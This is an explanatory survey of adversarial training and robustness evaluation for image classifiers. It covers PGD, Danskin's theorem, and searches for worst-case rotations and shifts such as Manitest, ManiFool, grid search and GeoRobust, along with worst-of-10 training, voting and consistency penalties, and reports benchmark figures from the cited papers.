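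Mądry and colleagues considered that test too weak. They point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7, a limit that lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey. The high score therefore means FGSM missed the worst changes.

### Projected gradient descent

A single step can overshoot the maximum loss. Suppose only one pixel can change, by an amount η of at most 0.3, and the loss is 1 + η(0.2 − η). The loss is rising at η = 0, so FGSM jumps to η = 0.3, where the loss is 0.97, lower than at the start. A step of 0.1 reaches the maximum, 1.01.

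Projected gradient descent takes many such small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the picture to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection limits each value to its allowed range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 can move between 92 and 108. If the search starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take the pixel to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

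For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. They used ε = 8, which is the same limit as 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their tests on a wide network used up to 20 steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

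The network trained with FGSM did better on FGSM examples than on unaltered pictures, but it misclassified every PGD example. It had learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that FGSM produces. Training with PGD raised accuracy under that stronger attack to 45.8 percent, a major advance in 2017, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 percentage points. In a narrower network, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell further, from 92.7 to 79.4 percent. When trained against PGD, some very small MNIST networks gave every picture the same label.

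To test whether PGD finds bad enough changes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. As they acknowledge, the experiments don't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, so a better attack could still lower a score measured with PGD.

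### Danskin's theorem

After PGD finds a bad copy, training treats that copy as fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce its loss. It isn't obvious that this reduces the worst-case loss, because another copy may become the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives conditions under which it does. Write the worst-case loss for one picture as

$$\varphi(w) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(w, x', y)$$

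Suppose that S(x) is closed and bounded, that L has a continuous gradient in w, and that a single copy x* has the highest loss. Then

$$\nabla\varphi(w) = \nabla_w L(w, x^*, y)$$

To first order, the change in the worst copy doesn't affect the maximum. In the earlier convexity example, the line 1 − w is higher than 2w − 1 at w = 0. The maximum therefore has the same slope there as 1 − w, which is −1, so a small increase in w reduces the maximum.

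Deep networks don't fully meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands exactly there. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, but this version still requires a copy with the highest loss, and the paper warns that a wrong choice can produce a zero gradient that stops training. PGD usually finds only a local maximum, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of the perturbation set, so the update still makes progress on that part.

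A different problem arises when several copies tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient of any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. To see how it can fail, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and two copies of a picture have the losses 1 + u + 2v and 1 + u − 2v. At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first copy is (1, 2), so a step of 0.1 against it gives u = −0.1 and v = −0.2. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. A smaller step in the same direction also raises the maximum, whereas lowering u alone reduces both losses.

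Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for such ties. On CIFAR-10, robustness increased faster early in training with this update, and training was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a common method of rescaling a network's internal values). The researchers say that current theory can't explain why.

Alternating between attack and training can also fail to converge, even with a linear classifier, if each side keeps making its best response to the other. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The same game has a unique equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

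Searching for the highest loss can also miss a copy that fools the network. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 on one copy and divides the rest evenly among nine other labels. On a second copy, it gives 0.48 to the correct label and 0.52 to a wrong one. The first copy has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.80 compared with 0.73, but only the second fools the network. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that attacker and classifier should have different objectives. They also link the usual formulation to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test pictures gets worse as training continues.

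### Worst-case distributions

Distributionally robust optimization considers changes to the data as a whole instead of giving each picture a fixed limit. An imaginary opponent can choose any distribution of pictures, but pays for its Wasserstein distance from the training data. This distance measures the least effort needed to turn one collection of pictures into the other. With squared distances, moving one picture by 2 costs as much as moving four pictures by 1, so the opponent can concentrate on the most vulnerable pictures. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that the problem can be solved one picture at a time, by replacing the usual inner maximization with

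$$\max_{x'}\ \big\{L(w, x', y) - \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2\big\}$$

The penalty λ replaces the radius ε. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find, and Danskin's theorem then applies. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that, for neural networks, the required λ is usually so large that the pictures barely move. With a smaller λ, separate searches for each picture get stuck at local peaks, and swapping two pictures' destinations would sometimes lower the total penalty for moving them. Their best method moves the pictures with a neural network whose design rules this out. On CIFAR-10, under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, it reached 57.7 percent accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 50.3 percent for ordinary worst-case training in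 the same experiment. Training took about six times as long.

### ℓ∞ robustness in 2026

Most work on ℓ∞ robustness still reports results on CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 models tested in this setting from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust model, published in 2024, is 93.6 percent accurate on clean images and 75.28 percent accurate under attack. The 45.8 percent from 2017 was measured with the original PGD test, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

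The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5 percent, almost 6 points more than the most robust model. The average difference between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design was 7.6 points. Robustness is lower on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even with half the pixel limit, 4/255. The 30 ImageNet models in the survey average 73.1 percent clean accuracy and 46.7 percent under attack.

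*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes a classifier with random behaviour that achieved a higher score, 76.63 percent on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Because the classifier's gradients vary from run to run, the attack used to test it averages them over 20 runs. The leaderboard models don't need this averaging, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

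A perfect score may not be a sensible target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found in a small study that people label only about 90 percent of AutoAttack pictures correctly, because the rest no longer fit their original labels. The perturbation set therefore includes changes that break the rule against altering what the picture shows. The paper also estimated that 2024 methods would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to match people, even with unlimited training pictures.

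### The same formula for different problems

Worst-case training on transformed digits, as in Teo and colleagues' work, and PGD training both search for an altered copy of an image that the classifier handles badly, then update the classifier. Later researchers knew of this similarity. Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, list rotations and shifts among the possible perturbation sets and credit Globerson and Roweis with early work on adversarial examples.

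The older research mainly aimed to improve accuracy on new, ordinary pictures when training data were scarce. The first papers on adversarial training partly shared this aim and reported lower error on unaltered digits as a benefit. Mądry and colleagues cared more about security in applications such as face recognition and malware detection, and accepted lower accuracy on unaltered inputs in return for resistance to attacks.

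People often write tilted digits, so a collection of ordinary handwriting already tests for tilt to some extent. But adversarial pixel patterns are unlikely to occur naturally, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so ordinary test pictures are almost useless for measuring a classifier's resistance to them.

If nobody is trying to cause errors, accuracy under typical changes may be the more useful measure, because worst-case accuracy can make a classifier look less reliable than it will be in use. The worst case matters when an attacker can choose the change, and so does how much the attacker knows. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the PGD-trained network had 50.0 percent accuracy against seven-step PGD based on its own gradients, but 64.2 percent when the attack used a separately trained copy. The distinction isn't strict, since the spammers in Teo and colleagues' experiment were also trying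 to fool the classifier.

The search problems also differ greatly in size. Teo and colleagues could try every option for each digit, which is impossible in an ℓ∞ ball. Gradients make it practical to search the ball, although they work poorly for rotations and shifts.

Shaham and colleagues directly linked the two lines of research by restricting the perturbation set to a small region of the surface formed by natural pictures. Under the linear approximation, the worst change then runs along the tangent to that surface, and training on it acts like a penalty on how fast the loss changes in that direction. Tangent propagation used a very similar penalty for handwritten digits in the 1990s.

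## How is the worst rotation or shift found?

Gradient methods work well for searching an ℓ∞ ball with thousands of dimensions, but they do badly at finding the worst combination of rotation and shift, which has only three parameters. Ten random guesses often beat them. Early work looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's prediction. Engstrom and colleagues instead fixed a range of transformations and looked for the one with the highest loss, as the min-max formula requires.

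### The smallest transformation that fools a classifier

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared classifiers in *Manitest* by measuring how far they had to transform a picture before the classifier's answer changed. This requires a single distance that covers shifts, rotations and scaling. Adding degrees of rotation to pixels of shift would be arbitrary, and the difference in pixel values can be misleading. If a single white pixel on a black background moves by one position, the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is √2, or about 1.41. The distance is the same if it moves by ten positions, because in both cases one pixel goes dark and another lights up.

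Fawzi and Frossard therefore add up the small pixel differences along the way, as the transformation gradually increases:

$$\text{length}(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt}\, x_{\gamma(t)} \Big\|_2\, dt$$

Here γ is a path from no transformation to the final one, and x with the subscript γ(t) is the picture at point t on that path. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path. Shifting the white pixel horizontally with bilinear interpolation gives a distance of 1.41 for one position and 14.1 for ten. A picture's invariance score is the shortest distance to any transformation that changes the classifier's answer, divided by the picture's ℓ2 norm. A classifier's score is the average over many pictures.

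Manitest computes this score on a grid of transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotation and 0.1 for scale:

1. Start at the original picture, with distance zero, and estimate the distance to each neighbouring grid point.
2. Go to the nearest grid point not yet visited and run the classifier on that transformed picture.
3. If the answer has changed, stop. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points and return to step 2.

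The search visits grid points in order of estimated distance, so the first one that the classifier gets wrong is the smallest transformation on the grid that fools it, provided the distance estimates are accurate. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

For combined shifts, rotations and scaling on MNIST, a linear support vector machine had an invariance score of 0.6, one with a Gaussian kernel 1.1 and a small convolutional network 1.5. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network reduced its test error only from 25.0 to 22.7 percent but made it much more invariant. Even so, the transformation that fooled the three-layer network was hardly visible for pictures with an average score or lower.

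### Following the gradient along the transformed pictures

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool. The search starts from the gradient g of the original label's lead over a chosen wrong label, taken with respect to the pixel values. Moving against g would reduce the lead fastest, but it would produce an adversarial pixel pattern instead of a rotated picture. ManiFool therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that a transformation can produce:

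$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top g$$

The matrix J has one column for each transformation parameter, showing how fast each pixel value changes as that parameter increases. Suppose rotation is the only parameter, a picture has three pixel values, J is (1, 0, −1) and g is (2, 5, 1). Then JᵀJ = 2 and Jᵀg = 2 − 1 = 1, so u = −0.5, and the search rotates the picture in the negative direction. The middle value has the largest gradient but doesn't affect u, because rotation doesn't change that value.

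ManiFool then applies a small real transformation in the direction u, so the result is still a transformed version of the original picture, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. It does this for several likely wrong labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. Each step also carries over part of the previous one to reduce the risk of getting stuck.

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool and Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits. With four parameters (two shifts, rotation and scale), ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per digit and Manitest took 29.5, and their average scores were almost the same, at 1.26 and 1.25. With shifts alone, the times were about equal, but ManiFool's score was about 9 percent higher, at 1.68 compared with 1.54. The higher score makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because ManiFool's search missed the nearest fooling transformation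 for some digits.

Because ManiFool is faster, Kanbak and colleagues could also test large ImageNet networks. Deeper networks were more invariant than shallower ones in the same family, but the 18-layer ResNet was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG. They didn't check the invariance scores against an exhaustive search. Engstrom and colleagues question how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum, because their own gradient search performed poorly.

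### Three searches over a fixed range

Engstrom and colleagues use their CIFAR-10 limits, 30 degrees and 3 pixels, for MNIST as well. For ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, they allow the same angles and shifts of up to 24 pixels, again about 10 percent of the picture's size. They compare three searches:

- **Gradient search** starts at a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step is 1 percent of the parameter's range.
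- **Worst-of-10** draws ten random combinations of angle and shift and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.
- **Grid search** tries the full grid of 775 combinations. The angles are 2 degrees apart. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small pictures and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

The gradient search uses the chain rule. The network's gradient shows how the loss depends on each pixel, and the interpolation formula shows how each pixel depends on the angle and shift. The other two searches need only the network's outputs, so they also work on a model whose parameters are secret.

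The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks:

| Change to the pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a gradient search of 200 steps left accuracy at 62.7 percent, slightly higher than after a single random change. Trying ten random changes reduced it to 20.1 percent with far less computation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient search, which had only one random starting point per picture. More starting points would have helped, but much of the benefit could have come from the random starts themselves.

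Rotations and shifts do more harm together than separately. On MNIST, grid search reduced accuracy to 71.0 percent with rotations alone and 89.8 percent with shifts alone. The two error rates add up to about 39 percent, but the network misclassified 74 percent of the digits when the search combined rotations and shifts. So at least a third of the digits were classified correctly under every rotation and every shift on the grid separately, and were misclassified only when the two were combined.

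### Poor local maxima and flat regions

Engstrom and colleagues plotted how the loss on individual pictures changes with angle and shift. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss on a picture is 0.1 at 0 degrees, rises to 0.4 at 6 degrees and is back at 0.1 by 12 degrees. For negative angles, it stays near 0.1 until −18 degrees and reaches 2.5 at −22 degrees. A gradient search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 6 degrees and stops, where the network still gives the correct label a probability of 0.67, so the picture counts as robust. A grid search that includes −22 degrees finds the error.

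The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient does little to guide the search. One likely reason is that cross-entropy barely changes while the network is very confident. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9999 to 0.9998, the loss rises by only 0.0001.

Interpolation adds to the difficulty, because the gradient depends only on adjacent pixels. If two adjacent pixels have values 0.8 and 0.4, bilinear interpolation gives 0.7 a quarter of the way from the first to the second, and the slope there is −0.4 per pixel. A bright edge two pixels further on doesn't affect that slope, although a shift of 3 pixels would reach it.

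For many ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network fall in separate ranges, with correctly classified angles between them. Testing only the largest allowed rotation would therefore miss many errors.

Mądry and colleagues' PGD searches in an ℓ∞ ball, by contrast, reached similar losses wherever they started, probably partly because they had more parameters to adjust. A search over thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction in which the loss still rises, whereas a search over one angle and two shifts has few directions to try and gets stuck more easily at a low local maximum.

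### Ruling out lost content

The CIFAR-10 test with a wide black border showed that these errors aren't mainly caused by content being pushed out of the frame. On ImageNet, accuracy under grid search was 15.4 percent with such a border, about half the figure without it. Engstrom and colleagues trained the networks in both tests on bordered pictures, so the border wasn't new to the networks.

Lost content may still explain some of the errors under shifts alone. On CIFAR-10, the border raised accuracy under the worst shift from 66.2 to 83.4 percent. For rotations alone, it lowered accuracy from 24.7 to 12.4 percent. The black corners aren't the main cause either. In another CIFAR-10 test, filling the gaps with mirrored parts of the picture instead of black lowered accuracy under grid search from 8.1 to 5.4 percent.

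### How often random guesses succeed

Suppose a share p of the allowed changes fools the classifier on a given picture. One random change misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent changes all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that worst-of-k finds at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Share of changes that fool the classifier | Success with 10 draws | Draws needed for 95% success |
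|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

If the classifier mislabels an image at only one of the 775 grid points, ten random draws from the grid will include that point about 1.3 percent of the time.

The formula also helps interpret the CIFAR-10 results. A single random change leads to an error 39 percent of the time on average. If p were 0.39 for every picture, ten draws would leave an accuracy of only 0.61^10, or 0.7 percent. The measured accuracy was 20.1 percent, so p must vary a lot from picture to picture. Engstrom and colleagues' counts of the grid points that fool the classifier confirm this. Most pictures have only a few such points, but a significant minority fail on 20 percent of the grid or more.

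A weak search therefore overstates robustness, sometimes badly. If a random change fools the classifier with probability p = 0.05 on half the test pictures and p = 0.2 on the other half, worst-of-10 would report about 35 percent accuracy. The true worst-case accuracy is zero, because every picture has some change that fools the classifier.

A weak search can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained against ℓ∞ changes. Under gradient search, the ℓ∞-trained network looked slightly more robust to rotations and shifts, with 81.2 percent accuracy compared with 79.8 percent for the ordinary network. Under grid search, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was only 1.2 percent, while the ordinary network's was 26.0 percent.

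Grid search can also miss errors, since it skips everything between its points. On ImageNet the gaps are 12 pixels wide, so 31.4 percent is an upper limit on the network's true worst-case accuracy. Comparing classifiers requires using the same search and budget for each one.

### Searches that divide the range

The computation needed for a grid search grows quickly as the grid gets finer, especially with more parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, use GeoRobust, a method that concentrates on promising parts of the range without abandoning the rest. It is based on DIRECT, a 1993 optimization algorithm, and minimizes the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

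GeoRobust treats the full range of angles, shifts and scales as a box and tests the transformation at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along each parameter, tests the new centres and chooses which smaller boxes to cut next based on their size and the margin at their centre. Size matters because the margin can fall further below its centre value in a larger box. If the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance, a box with centre margin m and half-width s can't contain a margin below about m − Ks.

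Nobody knows K for a large network, so DIRECT keeps every box that would have the lowest possible margin for some value of K. Take three boxes:

| Box | Margin at the centre | Half-width | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/2 | 3 − K/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 1 − K/6 |
| C | 2 | 1/6 | 2 − K/6 |

B has the lowest value if K is below 6, and A has the lowest if K is above 6, so DIRECT cuts both. C is always worse than B, so DIRECT leaves it for a later round. GeoRobust relaxes this rule and cuts more boxes in each round, because a graphics processor can test many transformed pictures at once.

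On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10 percent. GeoRobust reduced the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 74 to 46 percent, the same as a grid search, and took 4.5 seconds per picture on average. Random search with many tries reduced it to 49 percent. Under GeoRobust's attack with the same limits, the accuracy of 18 ImageNet classifiers ranged from 10.6 to 65.6 percent.

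If K is finite, GeoRobust will eventually get arbitrarily close to the worst transformation. But with n parameters, halving the maximum remaining error may take up to 2^n times as many rounds, or 16 times as many with four. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, reduce the problem to a single parameter by searching along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole range. They acknowledge that such a search could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly label a picture as robust.

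Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in gradient search outside classification. They used 100 pictures to test a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of a runway. APGD, a newer version of PGD with automatic step sizes, did no better than random search when only the camera's rotation varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median position error found by APGD levelled off at around 500 metres, while the median error found by GeoRobust exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds.

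Even a powerful search gives no proof that it has found the worst case. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search through computer-generated scenes in which 13 to 69 parameters control things like layout, lighting, shape and pose. Even with 13 parameters, a grid of five values each would have 1.2 billion points. Their strongest search used 150 million tries in total. Some of the available methods are certain to approach the worst scene eventually, but there is no way to tell when they have. Nugent and Deng therefore make claims only about the worst scene that a stated procedure finds, and apply the same procedure to every model.

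### A separate movement for each pixel

A rotation or shift moves all the pixels according to one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move on its own. Pixel i of the new picture takes its value from a position (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the original, which the attack can choose separately for each i. Bilinear interpolation supplies the value:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u_i, v_i)} x_q\,\big(1-|u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i-v_q|\big)$$

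The sum covers the four pixels q nearest to that position. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with two movements each, so the flow has 2,048 parameters instead of three. Rotations and shifts are special cases of this flow.

Unrestricted movements could scramble the picture, so Xiao and colleagues minimize a sum of two terms. The first is the amount by which the highest-scoring other label leads the wrong label that the attacker wants, and it stops at zero once the wanted label is in front. The second is a penalty, with weight 0.05, on differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels:

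$$\sum_{i}\sum_{q \in N(i)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here Δu and Δv are a pixel's horizontal and vertical movements, and N(i) contains the neighbours of pixel i. If one pixel moves right by 0.3 pixels and its neighbour moves right by 0.1, the penalty for the pair is 0.2. Shifting the whole picture adds no penalty, because all the pixels move by the same amount. Rotating it by 30 degrees adds a penalty of about 0.52 for each pair of neighbours.

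Gradients work well on this larger problem. Xiao and colleagues used a standard gradient-based optimizer to make ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks output a chosen wrong label in at least 98.8 percent of attacks. The altered pictures also looked natural. In a test with 93 people and ImageNet-style photographs, participants saw each original beside its altered copy for two seconds and picked the copy as more realistic 47 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were impossible to tell apart.

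The attack succeeded less often against networks trained with PGD on ℓ∞ changes, but it still worked 28 to 50 percent of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with the grid search results, because the penalty discourages uneven movement but sets no firm limit on it. Worst-case accuracy is defined only for a fixed set of perturbations, so measuring it for pixel flows would require a firm limit.

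## Does worst-case training beat random augmentation?

Training on the worst of ten random copies of each picture gives higher worst-case accuracy than training on one random copy. Engstrom and colleagues found this for rotations and shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the largest difference on ImageNet. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for giving different outputs on different copies of a picture. With this penalty, training on random copies did slightly better than training on the worst of ten without it.

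### Training on the worst of ten copies

A full grid search during training would require running the network 775 times on each picture before every update. Engstrom and colleagues instead use the faster worst-of-10 search and update the parameters using only the copy it picks.

An ordinary update takes one forward pass to compute the network's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Worst-of-10 training takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, so training takes about six times as long. Random augmentation draws a single transformed copy of each image from the same range.

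| Pictures | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one random change | Accuracy under grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
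| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, random augmentation alone removed most of the problem. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by only 1.5 percentage points over ordinary training, while worst-of-10 training raised it by 21. Under shifts alone, random augmentation lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.4 to 45.7 percent. However, ordinary ImageNet training already includes random cropping, which is a form of augmentation. Without the crops, its accuracy under grid search was 16.5 percent instead of 31.4.

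Engstrom and colleagues also trained on a wider range of rotations and shifts than they tested, up to 40 degrees and about 13 percent of the picture. With worst-of-10 training, the wider range raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.2 to 71.2 percent but lowered it on ImageNet from 52.8 to 50.2 percent.

Worst-of-10 training helps partly because ten random copies are more likely than one to include a rare failure. Choosing the worst copy also changes what the network learns from copies it already classifies correctly. *MaxUp* (2020), which trains on the worst of several random copies to improve clean accuracy, analyses this effect for Gaussian noise. After a small random change η, the loss is roughly L + g·η, where g is the gradient. Because g·η averages zero, random augmentation adds nothing to the loss, to a first approximation. But the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average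 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For noise of standard deviation σ, worst-of-10 training therefore adds about 1.54σ‖g‖₂ to the loss, which penalises steep slopes.

### Voting at test time

Engstrom and colleagues' other defence works with any trained network. It classifies several copies of the test picture, each randomly shifted by up to 5 percent and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and outputs the most common answer. Using more copies makes each classification slower.

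Voting helps when the network is more likely to be right than wrong on an altered copy of the picture it receives. Suppose the network chooses between two labels, is right on each copy with probability 0.7, and makes its errors independently. A majority of 11 copies is then right with probability 0.92. If the network is right on each copy with probability only 0.3, the majority is right with probability 0.08. This may be why voting lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under grid search from 26.0 to 18.8 percent.

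For the CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation, voting raised accuracy under grid search from 58.9 to 69.7 percent, which is about what worst-of-10 training achieved without voting. Combining voting with worst-of-10 training gave the best results, with 98 percent accuracy on MNIST, 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet.

A voting classifier can give different answers for the same picture because the copies it votes on are random. An attacker who can try many times may eventually get a wrong one, so the classifier's worst-case accuracy depends on the number of tries as well as the range of changes.

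### The drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet

Random augmentation lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.0 to 66.0 percent, while worst-of-10 training left it at 76.1. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the difference. It probably isn't due to chance in one training run, because augmentation over the wider range also gave low accuracy, 66.2 percent.

The augmented network may have lost accuracy on unaltered pictures because it was rarely trained on them. When training draws angles evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, only about one copy in 30 is within a degree of upright. The network was more accurate on randomly moved pictures (68.6 percent) than on unaltered ones. Voting, which moves each picture before classifying it, raised clean accuracy to 72.4 percent, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy.

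The missing black corners can't fully explain why unaltered pictures are harder. When Engstrom and colleagues surrounded every picture with black in both training and testing, the augmented network still did better on moved pictures (67.8 percent) than on unmoved ones (64.6 percent). The sharpness of unaltered pictures may contribute, since interpolation slightly blurs nearly every training copy.

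But the worst-of-10 network also trained on moved and blurred copies, and it kept its clean accuracy. The network may have learned more from the harder copies in the same number of updates, but no experiment tests this directly. Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that training on the original pictures as well does help clean accuracy. Adding the originals to the worst copies in each update raised clean accuracy from 91.8 to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy under grid search from 71.2 to 68.1 percent.

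The loss can be much smaller than ten points. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports results for VMamba, a newer type of network, on 100 ImageNet classes. Training with random rotations to any angle lowered its accuracy on upright pictures from 87.96 to 86.50 percent.

### Penalties for changing the output

Worst-of-10 training asks for the correct label on the worst copy, but it doesn't directly ask the network to give similar outputs on different copies. Yang and colleagues add this requirement as a penalty. Let f(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the labels for picture x, and let pⱼ(x) be the probability of label j that the network computes from those scores. Their two main penalties are

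$$R_{\ell_2}(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} \|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2$$

$$R_{KL}(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} \sum_j p_j(x') \ln \frac{p_j(x')}{p_j(x)}$$

The ℓ2 penalty compares scores, and the KL penalty compares probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training minimizes the usual loss plus λR, where R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. The usual loss can apply to the original picture, the altered copy or both.

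For example, suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog". Its scores are (2.2, 0) for an upright cat and (0.4, 0) for a tilted copy, so the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The ℓ2 penalty is 1.8², or 3.24. The KL penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Both penalties are positive although the network classifies both copies correctly. Neither depends on the true label, so if a network misclassifies every copy with the same scores, both penalties are zero and only the usual loss can correct the mistake.

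Yang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. They used the same limits as Engstrom and colleagues and averaged each result over five training runs. The last column for each collection gives accuracy under grid search:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
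| Random augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random augmentation with KL penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst-of-10 with ℓ2 penalty | 90.5% | 77.1% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 training removed 22 percent of the remaining errors under grid search on CIFAR-10 and 24 percent on SVHN. The gain in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, where a related penalty raised accuracy under grid search from 35.9 to 49.3 percent.

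Random augmentation also benefits from the KL penalty. With it, random augmentation did slightly better under grid search than worst-of-10 training without it, using a fraction of the computation. When both methods used the penalty, searching for bad copies during training still added about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on SVHN.

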